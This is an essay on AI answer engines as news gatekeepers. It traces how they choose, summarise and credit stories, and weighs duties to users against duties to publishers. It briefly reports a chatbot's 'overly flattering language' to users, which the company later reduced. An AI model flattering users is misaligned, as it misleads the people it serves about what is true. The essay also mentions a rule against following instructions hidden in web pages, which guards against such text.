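# AI answer engines as news gatekeepers and whose interests they serve

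## How answer engines choose, shorten and credit the news

An answer engine is a computer system that answers questions in its own prose, usually after searching the web. One form is a chatbot with web search, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Another is the AI-written summary on a search page. The best known of these summaries is AI Overviews, which Google places above its ordinary results for some queries, though the person searching may have wanted only a list of links. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) emphasise that people choose to use a chatbot, whereas Google inserts its summaries into a page they were visiting anyway, and many of them may not realise that a machine wrote what they are reading. Google says more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews. It also offers AI Mode, a conversational version of its search.

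Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* that only 1.3% to 5% of chatbot queries seek news. Because chatbots receive billions of messages a day, that is still many questions about the news, and each answer depends on a series of choices that the person asking mostly can't see.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a town called Millbrook closes its only road bridge. The town, the bridge and the newspaper in this example are invented, but the steps below are the ones that companies and researchers describe. The *Millbrook Courier*, a small local paper, obtains an inspection report and publishes a long story. Inspectors found cracks in the supports, and the council held the report for five months before acting. The council denies that the delay put anyone at risk. A news agency cuts the story to six paragraphs and credits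 the *Courier* in the fourth. A national news site runs the agency's version, and the council posts a notice about "essential maintenance". The next morning, a resident types "Why is the Millbrook bridge closed?" into an answer engine.

Google decides whether to show an AI answer at all. In *AI features and your website*, it tells site owners that AI Overviews appear only when its systems judge them "additive to classic Search", and that often they do not appear. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google through an automated browser with no search history. An overview appeared for 13.7% of them, though this is not the share for all searches, since the queries were all trending ones sent from one American location. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest, so the resident's full question is much more likely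 to bring up a summary than the words "Millbrook bridge" would be. Politically sensitive topics had lower rates. Google does not publish its criteria, so outsiders can only infer them by counting when overviews appear, as Xu and colleagues did.

With a chatbot, the equivalent choice is whether to search the web. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says ChatGPT may search automatically when a question "would benefit from current information", and the user can also tell it to search. Without a search, the reply relies on what the model learned in training, which doesn't include news as recent as a bridge closure yesterday.

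Next the system rewrites the question as search queries. Google's model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might also produce searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. ChatGPT works in a similar way, sometimes in rounds. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and then run a narrower search about a single compound and a conference. It can also use the user's approximate location and saved memories, so a vegan who asks for nearby restaurants gets a search for vegan ones.

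For Millbrook, the added queries might be about the inspection report, or about detours and the reopening date. If they are all about traffic, the material the system writes from may never mention the five months of delay. The company can see the rewritten queries, and so can any outside search provider that receives them. For instance, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* explains that ChatGPT may send queries from workplace and university accounts to Microsoft's Bing. The resident sees the queries only if the product displays them.

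In the next step, retrieval, the system searches for pages and picks the ones it will use in the answer. Google retrieves from its search index, the catalogue of pages its software has already read. A page qualifies if it is in the index, is eligible to appear with a snippet (the line or two of text under a link), and the site's owner has not withdrawn it from AI features. ChatGPT's search answers leave out sites that block OpenAI's search crawler. If the *Courier* has blocked that crawler, the paper's own story can't supply the answer, but the agency's version on the national site still can. The resident has no way to tell that the original report was missing, though the *Courier* knows its own settings.

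Ranking puts the candidates in order. According to a Google engineer's account in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, an AI Overview is a normal search with a few fan-out queries, using the existing retrieval and ranking, with a summary added on top. But Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were absent from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. They infer a separate mechanism for choosing sources, though fan-out alone could produce such a gap, since a page that ranks well for "Millbrook bridge inspection report" may not rank well for the question the resident typed. Either way, a publisher can't tell from its place in the ordinary results whether an overview will use its story. OpenAI discloses even less about ranking. It mentions "multiple factors" and doesn't guarantee anyone a place.

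The model then receives the question with text from the chosen pages and writes a few sentences, such as: "The Millbrook bridge is closed for essential maintenance after inspectors found cracks in its supports. The council has not announced a reopening date." Every word could be true, but the answer omits the delay and the dispute about it, and puts the council's phrase "essential maintenance" first. No editor at the *Courier* saw the text before the resident did. Readers would need the original article to compare the two, and most people who ask a quick question won't look for it.

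Adding citations is the last step. Google shows links to pages that support the response. ChatGPT may place citations in its text, and a "Sources" button opens a list of cited pages and other relevant links. Readers can check this step most easily, and OpenAI advises them to, because citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect". But even links that work and lead to supporting pages can fail to credit the outlet that reported the story. The Millbrook answer might link to the national site and the council's notice but neither link to nor name the *Courier*, which did the reporting.

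### What the model learned and what it looked up

An answer engine draws on its training and on pages it retrieves, and publishers have different stakes in each. In training, a model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. It doesn't store the articles as separate files, and it generally can't identify which article a given fact came from. Training also stops at some date before the model's release. Retrieval happens when a user asks a question, and the system can name and link to the pages it uses. A *Courier* article retrieved this way might bring the paper a visit, which an old article used only in training won't.

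A single answer mixes what the model learned in training with what it takes from the pages it fetches. A model trained on thousands of stories about bridges can fill a gap in the fetched pages with the explanation most common in those stories. Minici and colleagues count this among the reasons such systems are harder to study than search engines, since retrieval, training biases and later filtering are combined in one pipeline and outsiders see only the final answer.

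### Crawlers and the file that asks them to stay away

Both uses begin with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. For three decades, websites have usually turned crawlers away with robots.txt, a small text file at the top level of the site. Each group of lines names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. With the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` followed by `Disallow: /`, for example, a site asks OpenAI's training crawler to stay away entirely. *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for these files, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that they "are not a form of access authorization". A site that needs to enforce a block must use something else, such as a password.

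The file addresses crawlers by name, so a publisher can allow one use of its work and block another only if the company running the crawler gives each use its own name or offers some other switch. OpenAI has separate crawlers for training and for search. Google uses one crawler for both ordinary search and AI Overviews, so a publisher that blocks it leaves Google Search altogether. In June 2026 Google began testing a separate setting, which it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. "Grounding" is the industry's word for basing an answer on fetched pages. The main controls work as follows.

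| Control | What it governs | What it does not do |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Crawling for training | Keep a site out of ChatGPT's search answers |
| OAI-SearchBot (OpenAI) | Use in ChatGPT's search answers | Rule out a bare navigational link |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Page visits that a user's request sets off | Guarantee obedience: robots.txt rules "may not apply" |
| Googlebot (Google) | Crawling for Search, AI features included | Separate the links from the summaries |
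| Google-Extended (Google) | Training and grounding in some other Google systems | Cover AI Overviews or AI Mode |
| Search Console setting (Google) | Use in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Change a site's ordinary ranking |

The ChatGPT-User line is the contentious one. OpenAI's documentation once applied robots.txt to all three of its crawlers, but PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that the company removed that wording. OpenAI's reason is that a person, not an automatic process, initiates the visit. This is understandable, since browsers don't consult robots.txt either, but ChatGPT may show the reader a paragraph derived from the publisher's page instead of the page itself.

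Of the sites that the press-standards body IPTC checks, 41.3% block the crawler of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and about 38% block GPTBot, according to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Keeping a block list up to date is tedious because new crawlers keep appearing. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude) announced support for a single instruction that sites can use to refuse AI training by all four companies. None had put it into effect at the time, but Microsoft set a start date of February 1, 2027 and Google aimed for early 2027, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

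The instruction leaves a gap for news. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that it covers training but has no equivalent for search or for use in live answers, where the industry's attention has moved. Some companies voluntarily go further. Google also treats the instruction as a refusal of grounding in its chatbot, Gemini. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, describes how Microsoft lets sites refuse training, grounding or both and still stay in Bing's results. The *Courier*'s owner would need to know all this to keep a story out of the answer about the bridge, and the agency's version would still be available.

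### From the kitchen to the wire desk

Researchers use the term "gatekeeping" for deciding what passes through a channel to an audience, and in what form. The term comes from research on food that the psychologist Kurt Lewin led in Iowa during the Second World War. He studied why people eat what they eat and how to change it, and reported the work in *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*. Transatlantic Perspectives' *Kurt Lewin* recounts that part of the work concerned how to persuade women, as the "gatekeepers" of their households, to cook less popular cuts of meat. Food reaches the table through channels, and at certain points, or gates, a person or a rule determines what goes further. Lewin saw that news travels in the same way. He held that either impartial rules or gatekeepers govern a gate, and that a researcher must first find out who the gatekeepers are.

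In 1950, the journalism professor David Manning White published *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, reprinted 1964), a study of the wire editor at a morning paper in a Midwestern city. White called the editor, a man in his forties, Mr. Gates. For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates kept every agency dispatch he rejected, and after finishing his pages each night he wrote on each one why he had turned it down. He used 1,297 of the about 12,400 column inches he received, roughly a tenth. His reasons for rejecting dispatches included "Propaganda", "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides". Asked about his prejudices, he admitted to disliking President Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer. White concluded that the selection of news is "highly subjective".

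White's figures can also be read as showing that Mr. Gates had less power than White thought. Of the 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories in White's table, 640 were lack of space. The mix of subjects Mr. Gates printed was also fairly close to the mix he received. Labour news made up 5.5% of both, and national politics made up 14.5% of what he received and 15.8% of what he used, though he cut human-interest stories heavily. In *The Roots of a Sociology of News*, Reese and Ballinger (2001) argue that White overestimated the wire editor's power because the editor chose among similar stories that others had already selected. They add that studying which stories get in misses framing, meaning how a story presents its subject.

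By the time of Dimmick's *The Gate Keeper* (1974), researchers had therefore moved from the biases of individual editors towards the organisations that employ them. Reese and Ballinger described levels of influence, rising from the journalist's personal views through work routines, the organisation and outside pressure to ideology. Karine Barzilai-Nahon's 2008 theory of network gatekeeping turned to the people subject to gatekeeping, whom she called the "gated". How tightly they are constrained depends on their power relative to the gatekeeper, their relationship with it, their ability to produce information and the alternatives open to them. The *Courier* is strong in its ability to produce information and weak on the other three.

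Much of this carries over to answer engines. The rules for when a summary appears and how a query expands are routines, a company is the organisation, and governments, advertisers and publishers with contracts put outside pressure on it. Mr. Gates, the individual editor, has no obvious counterpart. Answer engines do not fit neatly under Lewin's "impartial rules" either, because people at a company set the rules and train the model that applies them. Minici and colleagues even use the term "editorial policies", because the chatbots they tested differed consistently from Google News, and from each other, in the outlets they showed.

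### What is different about an answer

An answer engine selects stories, as an editor does, and ranks them, as a search engine does with links. Unlike a search engine, it also rewrites the reports, and it can do so without showing the source.

Rewriting isn't new in itself. Mr. Gates edited copy and wrote the headlines. White told Reese and Ballinger that in 1947, on a newspaper's copy desk in Peoria, he had to edit the columns of Westbrook Pegler, an arch-conservative he disliked. When the managing editor remarked that Pegler's columns had been getting shorter, White answered that he was protecting readers from offensive language. He admitted to himself only later that his own politics had guided his cuts.

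The managing editor could catch him because the newspaper printed one version for all of Peoria, under Pegler's name, and anyone who had the original could compare the two. An answer engine writes a new text for each question, so two people who ask about the same bridge may get different answers, and there is no printed edition to check. Xu and colleagues had to build their own software to capture what Google had shown. Reese and Ballinger note a hope that online journalism, with unlimited room, would make selection less necessary, but a summary of two or three sentences has less room than Mr. Gates's front page did.

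White thought that an editor's standards should in the end refer back to an audience "who must be served and pleased", but the audience is only one of the parties with a claim on an answer engine. The resident of Millbrook wants a short, correct answer. The *Courier* wants its name on the story, and a visit or a payment that would help it afford the next one. Other people in Millbrook, who didn't ask the engine anything, have an interest in whether it becomes widely known that their council sat on the report, and in whether anybody is still around to find such things out. The company that runs the engine has its own interests, which influence every step from the trigger to the links. ChatGPT now carries advertising, and OpenAI runs another crawler, OAI-AdsBot, which checks the pages that advertisers submit and helps determine when to show their ads.

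## The view that an answer engine should serve the person who asks

On the simplest view of the Millbrook case, the company that runs the answer engine has one client, the resident who typed the question. She wants to know why the bridge is shut, and perhaps how long the detour will last. A good answer gives her this information in a few accurate sentences, drawn from whichever pages explain it best. Like any business, the company has to obey copyright law and keep its contracts, but it owes the *Courier* nothing more.

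There are good reasons to hold this view. The resident may have two minutes before she leaves for work, and she didn't ask to support local journalism. A rule that made the engine favour the paper that broke the story would sometimes give her a worse answer, for instance when the agency's six paragraphs explain the closure more clearly than the *Courier*'s long report. People are also wary of advice from someone with divided loyalties, such as a financial adviser who takes money from the fund he recommends, even if the fund is decent.

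### The search engine as adviser

The theory behind this view comes from *Speech Engines* (2014), a law review article about Google by James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, written when Google's results were mostly lists of links. Grimmelmann describes people who search as active listeners who go looking for the speech they want, and the search engine as their adviser. He argues that the law should help them get access to good search engines, and loyalty from those engines. Other writers at the time tended to treat a search engine as either a conduit or an editor. Those who saw it as a conduit, a passive channel for what websites have to say, wanted it to treat sites fairly, much as the law required of the telephone network. Those who saw it as an editor with opinions of its own thought the government should not interfere with its rankings any more than with a newspaper's front page.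 Grimmelmann objects that both camps regard the people searching as a passive audience.

He uses restaurants to explain the difference in *What to Do About Google?*, a column for *Communications of the ACM*. Suppose Google moves Le Snoot, which serves heavy French food, from first place to hundredth and puts Dave's Diner on top. If Google is a conduit, Le Snoot may have a grievance. If it is an editor, nobody does. If it is an adviser, what matters is whether the change helped the people searching, some of whom just want a grilled cheese sandwich. But hotel guests would be furious to learn that the concierge recommended Le Snoot because the chef had paid him. Under the adviser theory, a newspaper that loses its place in an answer has not been wronged, just as Le Snoot has not, and the reader has a complaint only if the company deceived her.

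Because people want different things, Grimmelmann sees no absolute standard of correct ranking, so he tests for honesty instead. As he restates the test in *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, a search engine does wrong when its ranking departs from the company's own judgement of what will be most relevant to the people searching, but not when that judgement is honestly mistaken. Google would fail if it had strong evidence that users preferred certain sites and demoted them to insert its own pages that it knew users would rather not see. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), he calls this "deliberately underplaying its hand". In his reading, the US Federal Trade Commission dropped its investigation of Google in January 2013 because it concluded that Google had not done this.

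A search engine user who distrusts the first link can try the second, but the Millbrook resident gets only one paragraph. She therefore depends more on the answer engine than Grimmelmann's searchers did on a search engine. That dependence strengthens the case for a duty of loyalty and also makes a breach harder to notice.

### Duties borrowed from doctors and lawyers

The law already requires this kind of loyalty from fiduciaries, who hold or manage something valuable for another person and must do so with care, in that person's interest and without self-dealing. Doctors, lawyers and accountants, for example, may not use what their clients tell them against those clients. *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), by the Yale law professor Jack Balkin, proposed similar duties for online companies that people have to trust with sensitive data. Balkin gave the reason in a second essay,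 *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015). Clients have to trust professionals because they can't easily observe the work and lack the skill to judge it, and users are in much the same position with companies that keep their operations secret while encouraging people to rely on them.

Balkin's proposal limits what a company does with information about the resident, such as her search history, but does not address which news the company shows her. He also cautioned that a search function alone does not make a service a fiduciary. Anyone who wants the answer itself to be loyal to her has to combine Balkin's point about dependence with Grimmelmann's about advice.

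In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), William Marks argues that Balkin's idea never took hold in law because digital platforms lacked a defined purpose, and because their users neither delegated anything meaningful to them nor trusted them in the way fiduciary law requires. Companies now cultivate that trust by marketing AI systems as advisers and companions. Whether a fiduciary duty exists would depend on how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. By that standard, a chatbot sold as an assistant is a better candidate for such a duty than an AI Overview, which Google shows to people who only typed a search.

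Fiduciary loyalty is hard to divide between parties. Grimmelmann asks whether eBay's stronger duty is to buyers or to sellers, and answers that anyone applying fiduciary theory has to reject the question, because nobody can represent both. Someone who thinks an answer engine should serve the person who asks might conclude that it should owe publishers no fiduciary duty at all. Grimmelmann himself concludes only that fiduciary ideas are little help where a platform has to settle conflicts between its users.

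### What a loyal answer would require

Loyalty most clearly forbids hidden payment. If the national news site had paid to be the source on Millbrook, the resident would need to know. Marks's duty of loyalty would bar such kickbacks, and Grimmelmann notes that the Federal Trade Commission warned search engines about undisclosed paid listings as early as 2002. Indirect interests are harder to deal with. In Grimmelmann's example, Spotify's licensing deals vary between music companies, so it has a financial interest in much of what it recommends. Banning every such conflict would rule out most of its recommendations, while requiring only a vague disclosure in the terms of service would make the duty meaningless. An AI company that has contracts with only some publishers has the same problem.

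A loyal company also must not steer the reader by selecting or wording the news to push them towards a conclusion that suits somebody else. Putting the council's phrase "essential maintenance" first would be steering if someone at the company had arranged it to please the council. If the council's notice just happened to rank well, it would be only a poor summary, though the resident would read the same sentence.

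Being candid about doubt would change the answer more visibly. She would learn that the council disputes whether the delay put anyone at risk. If the *Courier* had blocked the engine's crawler, she would also learn that the engine could not use the local paper's report.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its rules apply to all questions, including those about news. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models should act "like a high-integrity human assistant", which includes not steering users with an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* interpreted this as ruling out selective emphasis and omission, so an answer about climate policy would include both the economic and the environmental arguments.

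OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty now includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model through difficult cases. Summarising a disputed story in three sentences is a difficult case because something has to be left out.

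OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 ranked users below both OpenAI, which sets the boundaries, and application developers, who give instructions within them. It also listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. By default, it gave no authority to instructions found in fetched web pages. That rule guards against malicious text hidden on websites, but it would also mean that the model did not have to follow a request for credit on the *Courier*'s page. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully match the document.

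The companies disagree about what loyalty to the user permits in advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to Britain, Brazil, Japan and other countries by August. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that ads never influence answers, are labeled and kept separate from them, and may not appear near politics. It also reports no effect on its measures of consumer trust. This is weak reassurance, because users who couldn't tell an influenced answer from an independent one would go on trusting both.

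Anthropic says in *Claude is a space to think* that it keeps ads out of Claude because it wants Claude to "act unambiguously in our users' interests". It argues that even ads kept separate from Claude's answers give a company a reason to maximise the time people spend in the product, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. The argument also suits Anthropic's business, which sells subscriptions and enterprise contracts. The company leaves itself room to revisit the decision.

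A company can withdraw promises like these. Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, fear that even a legal fiduciary framework would make people complacent about the structural power of platforms. Pozen told the Los Angeles Review of Books that a company will put its stockholders ahead of its users unless the law requires its directors to do otherwise. His point counts more against voluntary promises than against loyalty as a standard, since the law could make loyalty binding. Marks thinks courts could start doing this now, without new legislation.

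### Who asks chatbots for news, and why

Every year the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford surveys how people get their news. For its 2026 report, YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets between mid-January and the end of February. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source. In the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. The most devoted followers of news use them far more than people who check it once a day.

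The way these users use chatbots is good evidence for the adviser theory. The most common use is asking follow-up questions (42%). About a third get the latest news (35%), ask for summaries (34%) or ask whether a news source is reliable (33%), and 30% want a story made easier to understand. When asked about their motives, 42% said they want more depth or explanation, 39% said they find AI faster than other ways of getting news, and 33% said they want news translated into their own language. A newspaper can't do most of this for each reader separately. Young people seem to value the help most. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six countries, 48% of users aged 18 to 24 had used AI to make a story easier to understand, against 27% of those aged 55 and over. Still, using a tool doesn't prove that it helps, and when researchers tested AI summaries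 on search pages, the summaries did not raise users' satisfaction.

Among chatbot users, 44% trust the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of the public as a whole. The Institute takes this as a sign that users think the tools perform reasonably well. But people who already trust chatbots may also be more likely to start using them, and the Institute itself thinks trust plays an important part in that choice. The 44% figure is therefore poor evidence that the answers deserve trust. It does matter to Marks's theory, in which people's reliance on a system can create a duty.

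The Reuters Institute's *Methodology* sets out the survey's limits. YouGov filled quotas for age, gender and region but did not draw a random sample, so the survey has no ordinary margin of error. The Institute disregards differences of two points or less, and the rise from 7% to 10% is only three points. Parts of Asia and Africa drove much of that rise, and the samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent only younger English speakers. People also misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds better, so the survey may overstate how many ask follow-up questions. The chatbot questions cover standalone products such as ChatGPT, so the 10% excludes people who see news only in an AI Overview.

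### What a reader cannot judge, and what she wants to hear

The resident can click a link to check that inspectors found cracks, but she has no reason to look for the five-month delay because nothing in the answer hints at it. The Reuters Institute found that people who click through from chatbots are more likely than those who click through from search or social media to do so to verify the news or learn about its source, but readers who check this way are more likely to catch false statements than omissions.

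One reply, following Balkin's reasoning, is that people who cannot monitor an adviser are exactly the people who need the adviser to have duties. That is right, but a company that sincerely believed the resident wanted only traffic news would pass Grimmelmann's honesty test. He also admits that the test, which examines a large company's motives, is hard to administer. Marks's duty of care covers more, because it requires competence at whatever the company built the system to do. A system that habitually left out the disputed part of a story could breach that duty even if nobody intended it to. Someone would still have to discover the pattern, and a single reader won't discover it from a single answer.

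A second objection is that the news people want may not be the news that informs them. Suppose the resident asks only for the bridge's reopening date. She gets it, is satisfied, and never hears about the inspection report. One reply is that adults may decide for themselves what to ask. OpenAI took this position in its 2025 document when it said it wanted to "avoid being paternalistic". The resident can also ask a follow-up question, though only about things she already has some idea of. The other reply is that loyalty means serving her interests as well as her request, as a good doctor mentions a mole that the patient didn't ask about.

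The two theories differ here because Grimmelmann's adviser goes by what users find relevant, while a fiduciary acts in the client's interest. In the Millbrook case the fiduciary standard gives the better answer, because one extra clause about the delay would help the resident decide how much to trust the council's next assurance about safety. But that standard also lets the company decide what is good for her. And the duty is no longer really to her if the reason for telling her is that a town needs informed voters.

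The last difficulty is that a question can be slanted. "Why did the council cover up the cracks?" assumes something that nobody in Millbrook has established. A resident who already believes it may well find the most accusing reports the most relevant, so under a literal reading of Grimmelmann's test, the company would be loyal if it showed her only those. This hardly matters for restaurants, but it is a serious gap for news. Supporters of the view can fill it by insisting that an adviser owes the client the truth even when it is unwelcome. In this case, the truth is that the evidence shows a delay and that the council denies the delay put anyone at risk.

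OpenAI has moved in that direction. Its *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 change to the Model Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In October the company adjusted GPT-6 to reduce "overly flattering language" for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which implies that the flattery had been a real fault. The adjustment matters for the third of users who ask chatbots whether a news source is reliable, since a reader who dislikes an outlet can easily phrase the question in a way that reflects that dislike.

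## The view that an answer engine owes something to the newsrooms it draws on

Publishers think the comparison between the *Courier* and Le Snoot is wrong. A concierge who stops recommending Le Snoot sends guests to another restaurant, but an answer engine that uses the *Courier*'s story gives readers the paper's own reporting, so they no longer need to visit the paper.

Suppose the inspection report cost the *Courier* $4,000 in a reporter's time, and the paper expected the story to earn $5,000 in advertising and new subscriptions. An answer engine can restate the main findings at almost no cost, and people who read them there have less reason to visit the paper. The story still covers its cost if the *Courier* loses a tenth of the expected income, but not if it loses a third. An editor who expects a loss will assign the reporter a cheaper story. Then nobody in Millbrook learns about the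 five-month delay, and the engine has no findings to restate.

Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from something without helping to pay for it. That complaint is the core of the publishers' case, and it is much older than AI.

### Facts, wording and a wartime news agency

Copyright gives the *Courier* only limited help because it protects expression, meaning the writer's choice and arrangement of words, but not facts. Anyone may report in their own words that inspectors found cracks and that the council waited five months. The rule makes sense because the reporter discovered the delay but didn't create it, and if the first person to report a fact owned it, the rest of the town would need permission to discuss its own bridge. But in investigative reporting the facts are usually the expensive part, and a good paraphrase can convey them without copying the wording.

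The U.S. Supreme Court confronted this problem in *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918). The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of about 950 daily papers that spent some $3.5 million a year gathering news. Its rival, the International News Service (INS), sold news to about 400 papers. INS staff bought early editions of AP papers in eastern cities, read the bulletins that AP members posted in public, and telegraphed the news to INS clients, sometimes rewritten. Because of the time difference, INS clients in the west could print an AP story as early as the AP's own members there. The AP had not copyrighted its dispatches, so the justices had to decide whether the law could protect the news itself.

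Justice Mahlon Pitney, writing for the majority, accepted that news is "the history of the day" and that nobody owns it as against the public. Someone who bought a paper could pass on its contents for free, but a competitor who sold the AP's news was trying "to reap where it has not sown". Pitney therefore gave the AP what he called a quasi property right, which held only against competitors and only while the news was fresh. He relied on the free-riding argument that if anybody could resell news the moment it appeared, publishing it would not cover the cost of gathering it, and the service would end.

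Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He wrote that once people voluntarily publish knowledge, it becomes "free as the air to common use", apart from a few exceptions such as copyright and patents. The law often lets people profit from one another's efforts. For example, it encourages businesses to follow a pioneer into a new market, even though they gain from the pioneer's labour and expense.

Brandeis called the injustice of INS's conduct "obvious", but he worried about what a new right would do to everyone else. Foreign governments had cut INS off from war news, so its 400 client papers stood to lose the reports altogether, and some of their readers might have had no quick way to get an AP paper. Nor could those papers simply join the AP, whose members and directors controlled admission. Brandeis argued that a legislature could investigate such things and might protect a news agency on condition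 that it supplied every paper at reasonable rates, but that a court could not run such a scheme. He also noted that in 1884 a Senate committee had rejected a bill that would have given newspapers eight hours of exclusive use of their news.

Parts of Pitney's reasoning fit answer engines well. He distinguished taking a rival's report from using it as a "tip" for an agency's own investigation, as the AP admitted doing. An answer engine that summarises the *Courier* does not check the story with the council. But Pitney's right applied only between competitors, and an AI company can say that it isn't in the news business. The New York Times has tried to counter that argument in its lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company. Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) reports that the newspaper cites Perplexity's tagline, "skip the links", as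 proof that the company sells a direct substitute.

Pitney's rule no longer binds American courts. In 1938 the Supreme Court, in a decision by Brandeis, ended the kind of federal judge-made law the rule rested on. A narrow version, called "hot news" misappropriation, survives in some states' law. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) found in April that the Times and other publishers had not plausibly alleged it against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), the judge dismissed the misappropriation claims for good, along with a claim by a nonprofit newsroom, the Center for Investigative Reporting, over "abridgment" of its work.

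Publishers have a stronger legal case when they can point to copied wording. In a case against the AI company Cohere, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the company may republish the "underlying facts" of news stories, but that the publishers had produced enough examples of copied text for a jury to consider, Press Gazette reports. The law therefore doesn't match the economic argument, because a fluent paraphrase takes as many visits from the *Courier* as a copied paragraph would but is much harder to sue over.

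### Payment, credit and control

Publishers tend to ask for payment, credit and control together. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* reports, for instance, that a coalition of German news organisations has demanded "appropriate compensation" and full control over how AI companies use its members' work. But these claims rest on different grounds, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

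There are two arguments for payment. The incentive argument is that the *Courier* needs enough money to go on reporting. In the example above, this justifies no payment if the paper loses a tenth of its income from the story, and about $670 if it loses a third, which is enough for it to break even. The fairness argument is that a company that profits from $4,000 worth of somebody else's work should share the cost, whether or not the paper would have done the work anyway. Brandeis's pioneer is a problem for the fairness argument, because people constantly benefit from each other's work without owing anything for it. His example is less of a problem for the incentive argument, but that argument depends on evidence that reporting really will shrink. It is possible to support payment without accepting the other two claims. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to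 newsrooms without requiring links or letting any paper refuse.

In 1918, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the only wrong that courts could recognise without new legislation was an implied lie, because INS, by leaving out the source, let readers believe it had gathered the news itself. He would have let INS use the AP's news immediately if it credited the AP. Brandeis replied that omitting the source implies only that the agency believes the story. Holmes's reasoning is weaker for answer engines, since few people think ChatGPT does its own reporting. The better argument for credit today is that a paper attracts subscribers by being known for its reporting, and a scoop doesn't help its reputation if readers don't know which paper broke it.

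Of the three claims, credit is the easiest to defend on its own. It costs the engine's company little, withholds no facts and helps the reader judge the answer, so even someone who thinks the engine should serve only the resident could support it. But credit won't pay the reporter, and if the answer garbles the story, being named harms the *Courier*.

That risk is one reason publishers want control over whether and how an engine uses their work. Another is bargaining, since a publisher that can't refuse has trouble setting a price. Copyright supports some control over wording, but control over facts has little legal support. Control over facts would also be the most worrying of the three for the public, because it could let a publisher do what Brandeis feared and keep news from people who have no other way to get it. A single paper would also find it hard to exercise that control while an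 agency's version of its story stays available.

Instructions to crawlers also have limited legal force. In December 2025 a federal judge ruled that the publisher Ziff Davis had not shown that its no-scraping instructions counted as a technological barrier under American copyright law, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The publisher had also claimed that OpenAI unjustly enriched itself, which is roughly the fairness argument in legal form. The judge dismissed that claim in the same ruling because federal copyright law overrides it.

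Publishers are now trying to state their terms in greater detail. The Really Simple Licensing standard, for example, lets a publisher specify what AI companies may train on, what they may summarise and what they must pay, but it works only if those companies adopt it. Columbia Journalism Review also points out that the deals publishers have already signed don't guarantee accurate summaries or consistent credit, so a newsroom can be paid without getting either.

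### What publishers say after a decade of platforms

*Journalism Zero* (2025) is the most detailed account of how news executives see these issues. It comes from the Tow Center, a research group at Columbia University's journalism school that has studied relations between publishers and technology companies since 2015. Between May and October 2024, its researchers interviewed 34 people in the United States and Europe: 24 from news organisations, six former executives of technology platforms, two representatives of AI companies and two AI experts. Everyone spoke anonymously, for 30 to 75 minutes. The researchers chose people for their experience and do not claim that the answers represent the industry. The interviews ended before OpenAI built search into ChatGPT, so comments about answer engines were often predictions.

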